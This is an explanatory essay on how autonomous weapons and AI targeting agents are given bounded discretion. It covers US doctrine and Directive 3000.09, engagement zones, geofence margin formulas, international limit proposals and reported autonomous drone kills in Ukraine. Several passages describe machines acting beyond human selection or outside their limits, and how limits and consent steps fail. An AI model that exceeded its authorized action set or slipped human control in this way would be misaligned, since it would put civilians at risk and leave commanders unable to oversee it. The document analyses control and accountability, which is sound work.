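# Bounded discretion for autonomous systems: what a machine may replan alone, and how to test that it keeps to its limits

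## Dynamic targeting and the meaning of bounded discretion

Bounded discretion is freedom to choose among actions within limits that someone else has set. Lawyers have long applied the idea to judges, police officers and other officials, to whom legislatures leave some decisions. It now matters for drones, driverless cars and software agents too, which are useful largely because they can replan, or change their plans during a mission or task when circumstances differ from what their users assumed. A drone that could only fly its original route would fail at the first change in the weather, but one that was free to change anything might do something nobody had authorized. The people who field such systems therefore have to decide beforehand which changes the system may make alone, which it must refer to a person, and which are forbidden.

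Armed forces have dealt with a version of this problem for decades, at first with human crews and more recently with weapons that can search for their own targets. The problem is most acute in dynamic targeting, which means attacking targets that a force found, or became able to attack, too late for its normal planning cycle.

### Targets that nobody planned for

Military targeting is choosing what to attack and matching each target with a means of attack. American doctrine once divided it into "planned" and "immediate" targeting. *Joint Publication (JP) 3-60* replaced those labels with "deliberate" and "dynamic" in the edition after that of January 2002. Deliberate targeting covers planned targets, whether scheduled (a unit attacks at a set time) or on call (a unit keeps an attack ready until someone requests it). Dynamic targeting covers targets of opportunity, which are either unplanned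 (the staff knew of them but had arranged no attack) or unanticipated (nobody expected them). A bridge is a typical deliberate target, and a mobile missile launcher that drives out of a tunnel is a typical dynamic one.

Deliberate and dynamic targeting differ mostly in how much time is available. For a deliberate strike, analysts study the target, lawyers check it, planners estimate the harm to civilians and a commander approves the result, often days ahead. In dynamic targeting, there are only hours or minutes to answer the same questions, often with the aircraft already in the air.

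US forces break dynamic targeting into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *JP 3-60* (2018) places them in the execution phase of a larger targeting cycle, and the U.S. Army's *ATP 3-60* covers them in a separate appendix. Soldiers often call the sequence the kill chain.

| Step | What happens | What can change after launch |
|---|---|---|
| Find | Sensors pick up something that may be a target | Where to search, with which sensor, in what order |
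| Fix | Operators or software establish what the object is and exactly where | The identification itself |
| Track | Sensors follow the object while it moves | Route, height, which aircraft does the following |
| Target | A commander decides whether to attack, with what, and under which restrictions | The weapon, the aim point, the decision to attack |
| Engage | A crew or weapon attacks | The final path, the moment of attack, whether to break off |
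| Assess | Staff judge the effect | Whether to attack again |

A plan can thus change at every step, but some changes matter much more than others. A new route during tracking uses some fuel, whereas a new identification during the fix step can change who dies. In a reservation to NATO's targeting doctrine, *AJP-3.9* (2016), Italy stated that in dynamic targeting, forces always acquire positive identification of the target during execution, at the fix step. The weapon may therefore be airborne before anyone has identified its target.

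The steps also become harder to tell apart when software carries them out. Suppose a drone is tracking a truck, loses it behind a warehouse, and detects a truck on the far side. If it is the same truck, the drone is still tracking. If it is a different one, the drone has in effect returned to the find step and selected a new target, though its log may look identical in both cases.

Some weapons already replan in the later steps. In Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's June 2025 raid on Russian airfields, operators picked the final target groups on their screens, but each drone could adjust its flight path after losing the radio link, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. Earlier versions of the Switchblade 600, an American loitering munition (a drone that circles, then dives on its target and explodes), could also keep pursuing a selected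 target without a link.

Outsiders have only limited access to the doctrine because the most detailed American manual, ALSSA's *Multi-Service Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for Dynamic Targeting* (2022), has restricted distribution. The doctrine is also changing. *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* (Amoussou, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report, based on internal documents, that the Pentagon approved a new version in April 2026 that opens the way to more use of AI in designating targets.

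### What the US directive covers

The main American policy on weapons that perform some of these steps alone is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It classifies weapons by the operator's role in choosing targets. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". This class includes operator-supervised weapons, which a person can override but which need no further input to attack. A semi-autonomous weapon system "is intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. A group could be a particular tank formation, but not all tanks of a given model.

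The semi-autonomous class allows more autonomy than its name suggests. Such a weapon may acquire, track and identify potential targets, cue them to the operator, rank the selected ones, time the shot and home in. These functions cover most of the find, fix, track and engage steps of the six-step process. The operator has to keep only the decision to select the target.

The directive allows autonomous weapons but requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Weapons must finish an engagement within the time and area that commanders intended, or else break off or seek new input. Most autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and from three before fielding. Several kinds are exempt from this review, including supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles against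 incoming attack by engaging objects, not people. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review in urgent cases.

Sources disagree on whether any country has fielded a weapon that performs the whole sequence alone. Just Security cites Ukrainian intelligence on the V2U, a loitering munition that Russia deployed in February 2025 and that can reportedly find, choose and strike targets with no operator. In *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande write that nobody has yet fielded true end-to-end autonomy on a drone, with the V2U coming closest, but later write that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems. Much of the confusion comes from how autonomy is defined. Israel's Harpy has hunted radar transmitters since the early 1990s and can do very little else, yet it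 arguably meets the Pentagon's definition.

The department's directive excludes autonomous cyberspace capabilities, unarmed platforms, mines, unguided munitions, munitions that an operator steers by hand, and any autonomous system that is not a weapon system. It therefore does not cover a surveillance drone that rearranges its own search. On a plain reading, it also does not cover a program that ranks targets for a human commander, even though the program's output may determine what a weapon later hits.

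On June 5, 2026, President Donald Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Secretary of War, the administration's title for the defense secretary, 90 days to update the directive and required a review every year after that. Senator Ruben Gallego of Arizona objected within a week in a letter described in DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*. He doubted that the "compressed" schedule left time to study the risks, and warned of friendly fire, civilian deaths, and adversaries deliberately provoking incidents with systems that the Pentagon had fielded hastily.

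The 90 days ended on September 3. No updated directive appears to have become public by early December, so the 2023 text stands for now. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026), published on December 2, covers the timetable for a new four-star headquarters for the military's drones, which is due to reach initial operational capability by October 1, 2027. The article mentions no new directive, but that is weak evidence by itself because the directive is not its subject and a revision could exist unpublished.

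In NSPM-11, the White House defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes "and take corrective action as needed", and steerability as the ability to shape a system's internal behavior toward given objectives. Engineers can build both properties into a system, but neither determines what the system is permitted to do. Even a perfectly controllable weapon could have far too much freedom until someone noticed and corrected the problem.

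### Agents in the command post

The gap in the directive's scope has become more pressing because a different sort of system, the AI agent, is entering the early steps of targeting. An AI agent is built on a language model and carries out a task by calling software tools. The model itself only produces text. A surrounding program gives it a goal and a list of tools, such as a database search, a mapping service or an email client. To use a tool, the model writes a short structured request, known as a tool call, that gives the tool's name and inputs. The program runs the tool and adds the result to the text that the model processes next. The cycle repeats until the model produces a final answer or the program stops it.

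Replanning is exceptional for a missile but routine for an agent, which seldom starts with a complete plan and can replan after every result. *Agentic AI Strategic Adoption in the DoD* (2025), a short CSIAC research report for the Defense Department, draws roughly this contrast between agents and earlier AI tools. It describes agents as systems that analyze data, make decisions and act with minimal human intervention.

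In June 2026 the Pentagon announced Agent Network, a project to use such agents in battle management, the work of tracking a fight and assigning forces to it. According to the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, the agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders within seconds. The contractors include Palantir and a smaller firm, Lumbra. Palantir's software underpins the Maven Smart System, the military's main AI targeting platform. Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) describes the aim as embedding agents in command-and-control systems like Maven.

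The department says that Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets" and that commanders remain in charge of every decision. Its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) describes the project's range more broadly, as running "from campaign planning to kill chain execution", and plans to deploy "initial targeting agents within the first year".

The two descriptions are compatible only on a narrow view of what selecting a target means. The directive defines target selection as identifying an individual target or specific group for engagement, and it does not count cuing potential targets to an operator as selection. An agent that offers a commander three options is cuing, but it has also excluded every other option, and a commander with seconds to choose will rarely look for a fourth. The value of the human decision then depends on how the agent chose those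 three. The directive, which was written for weapons, does not address this use of the agent's discretion.

Bondar and Mande would close the gap through the directive's definition. They argue that its test is already functional, because it depends on selecting and engaging, and that it should cover any agent able to do both, whether the agent is in a munition or is the software that commands one. That reasoning is sound, but they then extend the scope to any agent in the military "whose actions can lead to a kill or to destruction", which would include a program that schedules fuel deliveries. Just Security asks only for clarification of where agents belong. An intelligence security official at the department, who has no direct part in the project, raised a practical concern with Defense One (*Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*, 2026). The official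 said that many offices were starting to build their own agents, and that governing all of them would be nearly impossible.

### The hole in the doughnut

A guided weapon and a language-model agent are very different machines, but both are in the position of a subordinate who has some room to choose, which legal philosophy has analyzed carefully. In *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), the philosopher Ronald Dworkin compared discretion to the hole in a doughnut, because it exists only as an open space inside a surrounding belt of restriction. Describing a person's discretion therefore requires describing the restrictions around it. We can also ask under which standards and under whose authority the person has that discretion.

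Dworkin distinguished three senses of "discretion". Suppose a lieutenant orders a sergeant to take the five most experienced soldiers on patrol. The sergeant has discretion in a weak sense, because the order sets a standard but applying it takes judgment. In a second weak sense, an official has discretion when no one will reverse the official's decision, as with a baseball umpire's call. If the lieutenant instead tells the sergeant to pick any five soldiers, the sergeant has strong discretion, because the order sets no standard for the choice. Others can still criticize the sergeant for choosing stupidly or out of spite, since strong discretion is freedom only from the standards of a particular authority.

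All of these kinds of discretion occur in machines, often together. A drone that may fly any route to its search area has strong discretion over the route. A munition ordered to attack military trucks has weak discretion, because its software must distinguish them from civilian ones. If the munition is also out of radio range, its classification is final because no one can overrule it. The classifier then determines in practice what counts as a target, even though no one gave the munition any freedom over that.

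How much judgment a machine must use depends on how its users write its limits. Lawyers distinguish rules, such as a speed limit of 55 miles an hour, from standards, such as a ban on driving at excessive speed. In *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), Louis Kaplow distinguished the two by when they get their content. Lawmakers give a rule its content before anyone acts, while a court gives a standard much of its content afterward. Rules therefore take more work to write and less to apply, and they are worth the extra work where the same situation comes up often.

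Engineers like rules because software can check them. A drone can compare its position with a stored boundary many times a second, but it has no comparable way to check that the expected harm to civilians is not excessive in relation to the military advantage. Yet rules do not serve their purpose in every case. A no-strike circle around a hospital blocks an attack even when the building is empty, and it does not protect an ambulance a mile down the road. The writer of the limits can choose a rule that is sometimes wrong, a standard that the machine may apply wrongly, or a requirement that the machine stop and refer the question to a person, which is safe only if someone answers in time.

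### A notation for limits

A little notation makes it easier to compare limits on very different machines. Let s stand for a situation. It includes the time and place, what the sensors report, what the system has already done, and which approvals people have given it. Let A(s) be the set of actions that the system may take in s without asking anyone. Every action that the system proposes then meets one of three fates:

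- allowed, if the action is in A(s);
- referred to a person, if the action is outside A(s) but someone could approve it;
- refused, if the action is outside A(s) and nobody at hand may approve it.

The definition needs no addition to handle approval. When an operator approves an action, the situation changes from s to a new one that includes the approval, and the action belongs to the permitted set for the new situation. What the operator approved determines how long the action stays permitted and whether the approval also covers a slightly different action five minutes later.

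A loitering munition has approval to destroy one particular truck on an open road. It may choose among several approach paths and several moments to dive, all of which are in A(s). Then the truck turns into a village. The munition may still follow it, but must now refer any attack to the operator. If the radio link also fails, the munition cannot reach the operator and must refuse the attack. The permitted set changes with the situation, even though the munition itself stays the same.

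The system has discretion only when A(s) contains at least two permitted actions. If there is only one, the system merely executes it. An empty set is a design error, because the system will do something regardless; an airplane, for example, cannot stop in midair to wait for instructions. Designers therefore have to make sure that every situation leaves at least one permitted fallback, an action such as stopping, returning or asking that the system takes when it cannot continue within its limits.

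Some limits apply to a whole course of action rather than to any single act, such as a cap of three shots or a ban on sending out a file after opening a confidential one, so s has to include the system's history. A harder problem is that the system never has s itself, only its own estimate of s. If the software mistakes a school bus for a troop carrier, it can stay entirely within the permitted set for the situation it has computed while breaking the limits that apply to the real one. Better rules don't prevent this, because the error occurs before the rules are applied.

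### Ability, permission and levels of autonomy

A system's capability is the set of actions C(s) that it could carry out in situation s, and its authority is the set A(s) that someone has permitted it to carry out. C(s) is usually much larger than A(s), and the actions in C(s) but outside A(s) are the ones that need a safeguard. A new software version can enlarge C(s) without anyone deciding to enlarge A(s).

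Discretion also differs from a "level of autonomy". Engineers have drawn up many scales of autonomy, such as the six levels for driving automation, and military writers distinguish a human "in the loop", who must approve each attack, from one "on the loop", who watches and can intervene. A level grades a whole machine or one of its modes, while A(s) varies from moment to moment. A ship's defensive gun that fires automatically at incoming missiles and a drone that roams a province looking for vehicles could both count as supervised autonomous weapons, though the gun has almost no choices to make and the drone has many. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, recommended in *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) that the department give up such levels, partly because they focus attention on the computer rather than on how people and machines share the work.

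The Altius 600 and 700, drones made by the American company Anduril, show why the distinctions matter. According to Just Security, they can recognize and track targets and coordinate attacks as a group, and Anduril has marketed them as having an operator on the loop. In a 2023 interview, however, the company's chief executive said that once an Altius has identified a potential target, the operator makes the final call on whether to engage. Marketing copy and one interview are thin evidence of practice in the field, but the arrangement is clear enough. Attacking alone is in C(s) but not in A(s), so the drone must refer that decision to a person.

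Just Security concludes that such a drone could be an autonomous weapon but operates as a semi-autonomous one, and that the choice to let a weapon act alone is part of what makes it autonomous. The directive's wording only partly supports this. It defines an autonomous weapon by what the weapon "can" do and a semi-autonomous weapon by what it "is intended" to do, so an Altius that can attack alone, but that its users mean to fire only with consent, seems to meet both definitions. The rules on senior review give more weight to intention, because they exempt a semi-autonomous weapon if it has no mode in which its makers or users intend it to work autonomously. Combatant commanders need specific approval to use or modify a weapon in a way that falls outside the exemptions.

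That obligation applies to people, and whether anything constrains the drone itself depends on how Anduril built the consent step. If the drone can't arm its warhead without a signal from the operator, C(s) also excludes attacking alone. If consent is a software setting, a technician with the right password could move the attack from referred to allowed without changing the hardware.

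## Engagement zones: limits of time, area and target

An engagement zone sets where, when and against what kinds of target a weapon may use force. A commander might let a munition attack armored vehicles in one valley between 2:00 and 2:40 p.m. Engagement zones suit weapons that may lose contact with their operators, because the operators can load all three limits before launch and the weapon can check them without a radio link.

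In the notation for permitted actions, a zone consists of a region R, a time window from t0 to t1, and a set K of target kinds. An attack belongs to A(s) only if the object is in R, the time is within the window, and the object's kind is in K. The zone restricts only the use of force, so the munition may still choose its own route to the valley and search it in any order. Geofences, which limit where a vehicle may travel, are a separate device.

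To stay within its limits, the weapon must estimate the time, its position and the type of target, and some of these estimates are much more accurate than others. A cheap clock drifts by less than a second in an hour. A satellite receiver gives the position to within a few meters unless someone jams it or feeds it false signals, as both sides in Ukraine routinely do. Identifying an object requires a classifier, which makes mistakes even in good weather when nobody is trying to fool it. Time limits are therefore reliable, area limits fairly reliable and target limits the least reliable, although misidentifying a target is an obvious way to kill a civilian. Users can compensate by making the area and time window so small that few objects other than the intended targets come within reach.

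### Finish, stop or ask

A US Department of Defense directive requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to complete an engagement within the intended time and area, and within other relevant constraints. A weapon that cannot do so must terminate the engagement or ask an operator. The directive requires "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will comply with these rules.

The rule sets no numerical limits on time or area. An operation lasting ten minutes over a crossroads can satisfy it, and so can one lasting two days over a province, though the second may not meet the directive's separate requirement for appropriate human judgment. The rule also does not mention kinds of target, so limits on these have to fall under the "other" constraints. "Sufficient confidence" is a standard for testing, training and doctrine, and does not guarantee how any single weapon will behave.

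Engineers have to settle several details before a weapon can follow the rule. If a munition needs eight seconds to dive, it must commit at least eight seconds before the window closes, or the engagement will end outside it. A munition that has lost its link cannot contact its operators, so it has to terminate the engagement. A reusable drone can then fly home, but a loitering munition without landing gear has to end its flight another way. It can detonate in the air, disarm its warhead and crash, or dive into ground that its users believe is empty. Its users therefore need to plan where it can end its flight as well as where it can attack.

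Changing the zone can also mean that the weapon needs new approval. Under the directive, a modified version of an autonomous weapon needs a new senior review if its intended environments or target sets differ so much from the original ones that the earlier approval doesn't cover them. Adapting a desert weapon for use in a city might require a new review, but giving it new coordinates in the same desert would be unlikely to.

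### Weapons that already carry such limits

The Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition that hunts radars, has a simple engagement zone. Its crew chooses an area before launch. The munition flies there, circles, and compares the radar signals it receives with a stored library. When a signal matches, the Harpy dives at the transmitter. If the radar shuts down during the dive, the munition can pull up and resume its search. If it finds nothing before its endurance runs out, it destroys itself. The flight plan sets the area, the munition's endurance limits the time, and the library sets the kind of target.

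The library is a good filter because few civilian objects transmit like an air-defense radar. But it contains no information about what is near the radar, so a transmitter on the roof of an apartment building produces the same match as one in an empty field.

The American HARM missile also homes on radar signals, but it flies for minutes, while the Harpy can circle for hours, and aircrews usually fire it at a radar that is already transmitting. Without a limit on area, even a flight of minutes can end far from the intended target. In April 1999, during the Kosovo war, a HARM that a NATO aircraft had fired at a Yugoslav radar hit a house in a suburb of Sofia, Bulgaria, about 50 km beyond the border, but injured no one. Later versions of the missile added satellite navigation, which lets crews restrict where it may strike.

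Homing munitions often rely on a smaller and less visible zone. An anti-ship missile such as the American Harpoon can fly most of the way with its radar seeker off and switch it on only near the target ship's expected position. The seeker then searches a limited patch of sea, which engineers call its acquisition basket. If the crew sets the seeker to switch on late, the basket is small, so it is less likely to contain a passing ferry, but the warship is more likely to have sailed out of it. Switching on early has the opposite effects.

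The directive's glossary counts such munitions as semi-autonomous, provided that tactics and procedures maximize the probability that the basket holds only targets an operator has selected. The missile may be unable to tell the selected ship from another of similar size. Hitting the right ship then depends on the basket being small and on someone having located the target recently.

A well-defined zone may still not satisfy the people who authorize a weapon's use. Crews could program the original version of Britain's Brimstone missile, for example, to search one area for the radar signature of armored vehicles and to destroy itself if it found none. But British rules of engagement in Afghanistan required a person to control the choice of each target, so the Royal Air Force adopted a second version that an operator could guide with a laser.

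### Why minutes matter

Suppose an operator identifies a military truck and sends a munition after it, but then nobody can see the truck. The truck can drive at 30 km/h, or half a kilometer a minute. So t minutes after the last sighting, it may be anywhere in a circle with a radius of 0.5t km and an area of π(0.5t)² square kilometers. The area grows with the square of the time, so a delay ten times as long makes the search area a hundred times as large.

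The area may also contain civilian vehicles that the munition's classifier cannot distinguish from the truck. If these are scattered independently at random, with an average of one per 100 square kilometers, the expected number in the circle, m, is its area in square kilometers divided by 100. The chance that the circle contains at least one is 1 − e^(−m).

The munition may still attack the real truck when a matching civilian vehicle is present. If it picks at random among all the vehicles that match, including the real truck, the chance that it picks a civilian one is 1 − (1 − e^(−m))/m.

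| Minutes since the last sighting | Radius | Area | Chance that a lookalike is present | Chance of attacking a lookalike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 km | 3 km² | 3% | 2% |
| 5 | 2.5 km | 20 km² | 18% | 9% |
| 10 | 5 km | 79 km² | 54% | 31% |
| 20 | 10 km | 314 km² | 96% | 70% |

The inputs are invented. A real truck mostly keeps to roads, which shrinks the area it can reach, but civilian vehicles use the same roads. Ignoring roads could therefore make the estimate either too high or too low. Speed widens the search area just as time does, so at 60 km/h the truck would be as hard to find after ten minutes as it is here after twenty.

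Even in a fixed area, the chance of encountering a lookalike grows with time. Suppose the munition waits for the truck in a circular zone with a radius of 1 km. The chance that a lookalike is inside at any one moment is only 3%. But if the civilian vehicles also travel at 30 km/h, in random directions, an average of about 0.6 will enter the circle every hour. Over a two-hour wait, the chance that at least one appears is about 71%. A loitering weapon therefore needs either a short time window, even when its area is small, or a type of target as distinctive as an air-defense radar.

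A fresh look by a person, or unbroken tracking by a sensor, sets the elapsed time back to zero.

### Proposals for international limits

In 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organization that promotes the law of war, recommended that states ban two classes of autonomous weapons: those whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and those designed or used to attack people. For all other autonomous weapons, it proposed limits on the duration, geographical area and scale of use. It would also restrict targets to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, keep the weapons out of places where civilians are present, and require human supervision with time to intervene.

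An engagement zone defined only by area, time and target type does not limit the number of attacks, so it would permit one or five hundred. The number matters legally because commanders must weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military advantage of an attack, and they can hardly do so without knowing how many strikes they are launching. Software can easily enforce a cap on strikes for a single weapon. For a group of weapons that may lose contact with one another, users would have to divide the cap among them before launch.

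Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020), in *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a joint study by the ICRC and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), explain why such limits are needed at all. The environment triggers an autonomous weapon, so the person who activates it does not know exactly what it will hit, or when, or where. They propose to combine controls of three types:

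- limits on the weapon's use, including its task, target types, operating time, area and effects, together with ways to deactivate it and make it fail safely;
- control of the environment, such as using the weapon only where there are no civilians, or keeping civilians out during the operation;
- interaction between people and the machine, so that a user can supervise it and intervene where necessary.

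In the truck example, a limit on area or time shrinks the circle, clearing civilians from the area lowers the density of lookalikes, and a supervisor who takes another look restarts the count of time since the last check. Each of these can partly make up for weakness in another, which is a good reason to combine them rather than set a universal figure in minutes or square kilometers. Twenty minutes over open ocean may be safer than two minutes over a market town. But without a universal figure, outsiders have trouble telling whether a state has complied. Under the legal test that Boulanin and colleagues offer, a user must have "reasonable certainty" about the weapon's effects and be able to limit them as the law requires, and two honest lawyers could apply that test differently to the same mission.

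The United Nations has discussed similar limits under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with separate protocols for particular weapons. The convention's group of governmental experts stated in its 2023 report that countries should, when necessary, limit the types of target a system can engage and the duration, geographical scope and scale of its operation. The words "when necessary" leave each country to decide when a limit applies. The group included similar limits in its "rolling text", a draft that it revised over the following sessions as the possible basis of an agreement.

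The group adopted its final report in September 2026. The opinion piece *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) calls the report a good start but objects that it leaves a gap for weapons operating where nobody can observe them. Once an enemy jams a drone, people can influence it only through the inputs they made before launch. An engagement zone partly answers this objection, since limits stored on board keep working without a link. It does not settle who is responsible if the weapon breaks those limits, or whether approving a zone in advance amounts to approving each attack inside it.

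Governments took up the report at the CCW's review conference in Geneva, which ended early on November 21, 2026. They agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but did not commit to binding rules, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, had proposed negotiations on a set of rules, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres had set 2026 as the deadline for starting them. The convention works by consensus, so any member can block a decision.

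According to Løvold (2026) in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, a clear majority at first supported negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. In the last hours of the talks, the text still included a proposal to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and both had been removed by 3:30 in the morning. States instead agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" whose legal force remains undecided.

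Løvold writes for Lex International, an advocacy group that wants a treaty, and blames both the United States and Russia. The late-night objections Løvold describes in detail are Russian, and the Associated Press also reports that campaigners mostly blame Russia for the obstruction. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" but conceded that it could be seen positively or negatively. No new treaty will set limits on engagement zones before 2028. Until then, those limits depend on the existing law of war and each country's own policy.

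### Near Bakhmut: an area and little else

Ten Ukrainian quadcopters reportedly attacked Russian soldiers with no human involvement near Chasiv Yar, a town west of Bakhmut, in about mid-2024. The test became public in June 2026, when Alexander Kokhanovskyy, head of the drone maker Aero Center, described it to *New Scientist*. The drones flew to the front line and then switched on an AI mode, nicknamed "Terminator", that searched for targets and attacked them. Operators had no video or connection. AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers* quotes Kokhanovskyy as saying that "everything it sees will be killed" in "this particular area".

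Nearly all of this rests on Kokhanovskyy's word. Ukraine has not confirmed the test, as Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) notes, and its official position is that it fields no such systems. The German broadcaster ntv's *KI soll erstmals eigenständig Soldaten getötet haben* (2026) presents the deaths as a manufacturer's claim. Castellanos-Jankiewicz treats them as fact, which the evidence does not justify.

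Even by Kokhanovskyy's account, nobody saw the attack. InternetUA's *Україна провела випробування, під час якого повністю автономні дрони знищили російських військових* (2026) reports that piloted drones went to check afterward and found "a couple" of dead Russian soldiers, so the company concluded that the autonomous drones had killed them. That is plausible, but the soldiers could have died in other ways, since this was one of the most heavily contested stretches of the front. The company has not repeated the test.

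If the account is accurate, the area was the only deliberate limit on the drones' engagement zone, though batteries also kept the period short. The target set K seems to have contained everything, or at least everything the software could detect as a target, and the public accounts do not explain what that was. Civilians were then protected only if they were absent from the area, which is a control on the environment and not on the weapon. Assuming their absence may have been reasonable along a front line that most residents had fled, but it would not protect medics or wounded or surrendering soldiers, who are protected by the law of war and likely to be where the fighting is. A smaller area or a shorter window would have exposed fewer people, but it would not have made the drones better at recognizing which of them they must not attack.

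### Zaporizhzhia: a narrow zone in the wrong place

On July 6, 2026, a Russian Molniya drone killed three civilians at a gas station in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine: a 19-year-old university student and two men aged 41 and 48. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) reports that Ukraine considers these the first documented civilian deaths from a drone with an AI targeting system. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarizes the fullest account, a *New York Times* investigation.

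The evidence that the drone worked alone comes mostly from Ukrainian officers, drone experts and forensic investigators who examined wreckage. They said the drones had cameras but no antennas for contacting an operator, and that the fatal one flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals. The drone contained an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a computer that costs a few hundred dollars. Nvidia does not sell it in Russia, but resellers do (Ruberry, 2026, *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*). Investigators said the computer's memory was unencrypted and held terrain images for navigation and code showing which kinds of target the system had learned to recognize.

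*Times* reporters saw the wreckage of two of the AI-equipped drones and photographed the computer in each. The article did not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people. The physical evidence makes remote control unlikely, but a drone flying to fixed coordinates would also need no antenna and could use the same terrain images. The evidence for target selection is the code, and the public description of the code comes from one side in the war.

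Investigators believe that an operator programs such a drone to fly to a particular place, in this case the gas station, and that the drone then selects a target of a kind it can recognize, such as a propane tank. According to Castellanos-Jankiewicz, this drone failed to clear a building and exploded near people who were sheltering.

By that account, the zone was limited to a single gas station, the end of one flight and one type of container. It was far narrower than the zone near Bakhmut in area, time and target, yet it still failed to protect people at the gas station. One reason is the choice of place, which a more precise weapon could not have corrected. Anyone would expect to find civilians at a gas station. It is also not military by nature, so the ICRC's proposed limit on targets would exclude it unless the limit made an exception for civilian objects that an army is using.

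In addition, a zone only restricts where a weapon may aim, and the weapon may explode and kill people elsewhere. For example, a drone that clips a building has left its planned course with a live warhead. To limit the harm, its designers would have to add a margin around the target for the blast and for navigation errors, and a fallback that disarms the warhead when the final approach goes wrong.

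Castellanos-Jankiewicz argues that the operators "selected a target category, not a victim", and that it is therefore hard to assign blame under law built on individual intent. This description fits the deaths, but the operators' choice may have been more specific than it suggests. If they sent the drone to attack the propane tanks at one named station, they had arguably selected a specific target group, and the Pentagon's definitions class a weapon intended only for such attacks as semi-autonomous. If they sent it to the station to attack anything on its target list, the case for calling it autonomous is stronger. The published evidence does not establish which they did.

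Investigators could try to answer such questions in Zaporizhzhia because several drones failed to explode, and they had a computer with readable memory to examine. A drone that detonates as intended may destroy its record, and the next version may be encrypted. Small Wars Journal warns that weapons without a data link may also leave no operator logs or video, which makes violations harder to verify and easier to deny.

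## Geofences: limits on where a vehicle may go

A geofence is a boundary, stored in software, that a vehicle must not cross. It can keep the vehicle inside an area, such as a farmer's drone over one field, or outside one, such as the area around an airport. Drone geofences usually also set a maximum altitude. *SAFEGUARD*, by Young, Dill and colleagues, describes a NASA device that accepts one stay-in region per flight and many stay-out regions.

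A geofence limits where a vehicle may go. It doesn't limit where the vehicle's weapons strike, as an engagement zone does, so an armed drone can stay inside its fence and fire a missile at something eight kilometers outside it. Even an unarmed drone can do harm beyond the boundary, and Young and colleagues want designers to allow for fast-moving parts that an aircraft may throw across it. But enforcing a geofence requires only the vehicle's own position and motion, not a target classifier.

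### How a fence works

Throughout the trip, the software repeatedly estimates the vehicle's position, checks whether that position is inside the permitted region, predicts where the vehicle is heading, and starts a fallback if the vehicle would otherwise cross its boundary.

For the second step, programmers usually store the region as a polygon, a list of corners joined by straight edges. One common test draws two crossed axes centered on the vehicle, forming four arms. The program follows the polygon's edges all the way around, adding one whenever an edge crosses an arm counterclockwise and subtracting one whenever it crosses clockwise. If the total is zero, the vehicle is outside. If the total is four or minus four, the boundary has gone once around the vehicle, so the vehicle is inside.

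A moving vehicle also needs room to stop, and three distances add up to the margin it requires. The vehicle may be closer to the boundary than its software estimates, by as much as the position error. It keeps moving at full speed until the software reacts and the brakes or motors respond, which adds speed × delay. Then it slows down. Stopping takes speed / deceleration seconds at an average of half the original speed, which adds speed² / (2 × deceleration). So:

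margin = position error + speed × delay + speed² / (2 × deceleration)

A drone with a position error of up to 5 m, a delay of 0.5 s and a deceleration of 5 m/s² needs 35 m to stop before the boundary if it is flying straight at it at 15 m/s (34 mph). That allows 5 m for the position error, 7.5 m for the delay and 22.5 m for braking. At 30 m/s it would need 110 m, and at 5 m/s only 10 m. If the same drone flies down the middle of a corridor 20 m wide, it has 10 m on each side, so its speed toward either edge must never exceed 5 m/s.

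The margin changes which actions belong to the permitted set A(s). A drone that is 20 m from the fence and heading for it at 15 m/s is still inside, but braking may not keep it there. The software therefore has to rule out that speed earlier, while braking can still reliably keep the drone inside.

The formula assumes still air and a vehicle that can brake in a straight line. A fixed-wing drone has to turn, and at 15 m/s with its wings banked at 30 degrees, its turning radius is about 40 m. A drone that cuts its motors at a height of 30 m falls for about 2.5 seconds without braking and, ignoring air resistance, travels 37 m forward. This raises the total margin from 35 m to about 50 m, and a tailwind increases it further.

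### When the position is missing or false

A drone that loses its satellite signal can still estimate its position from motion sensors, but the errors build up quickly. If the sensors misjudge acceleration by a constant 0.05 m/s², the estimate is wrong by 10 m after 20 seconds and by 90 m after a minute. As the position error in the formula grows, eventually no point inside the fence is far enough from the edge, and the drone has to use a fallback.

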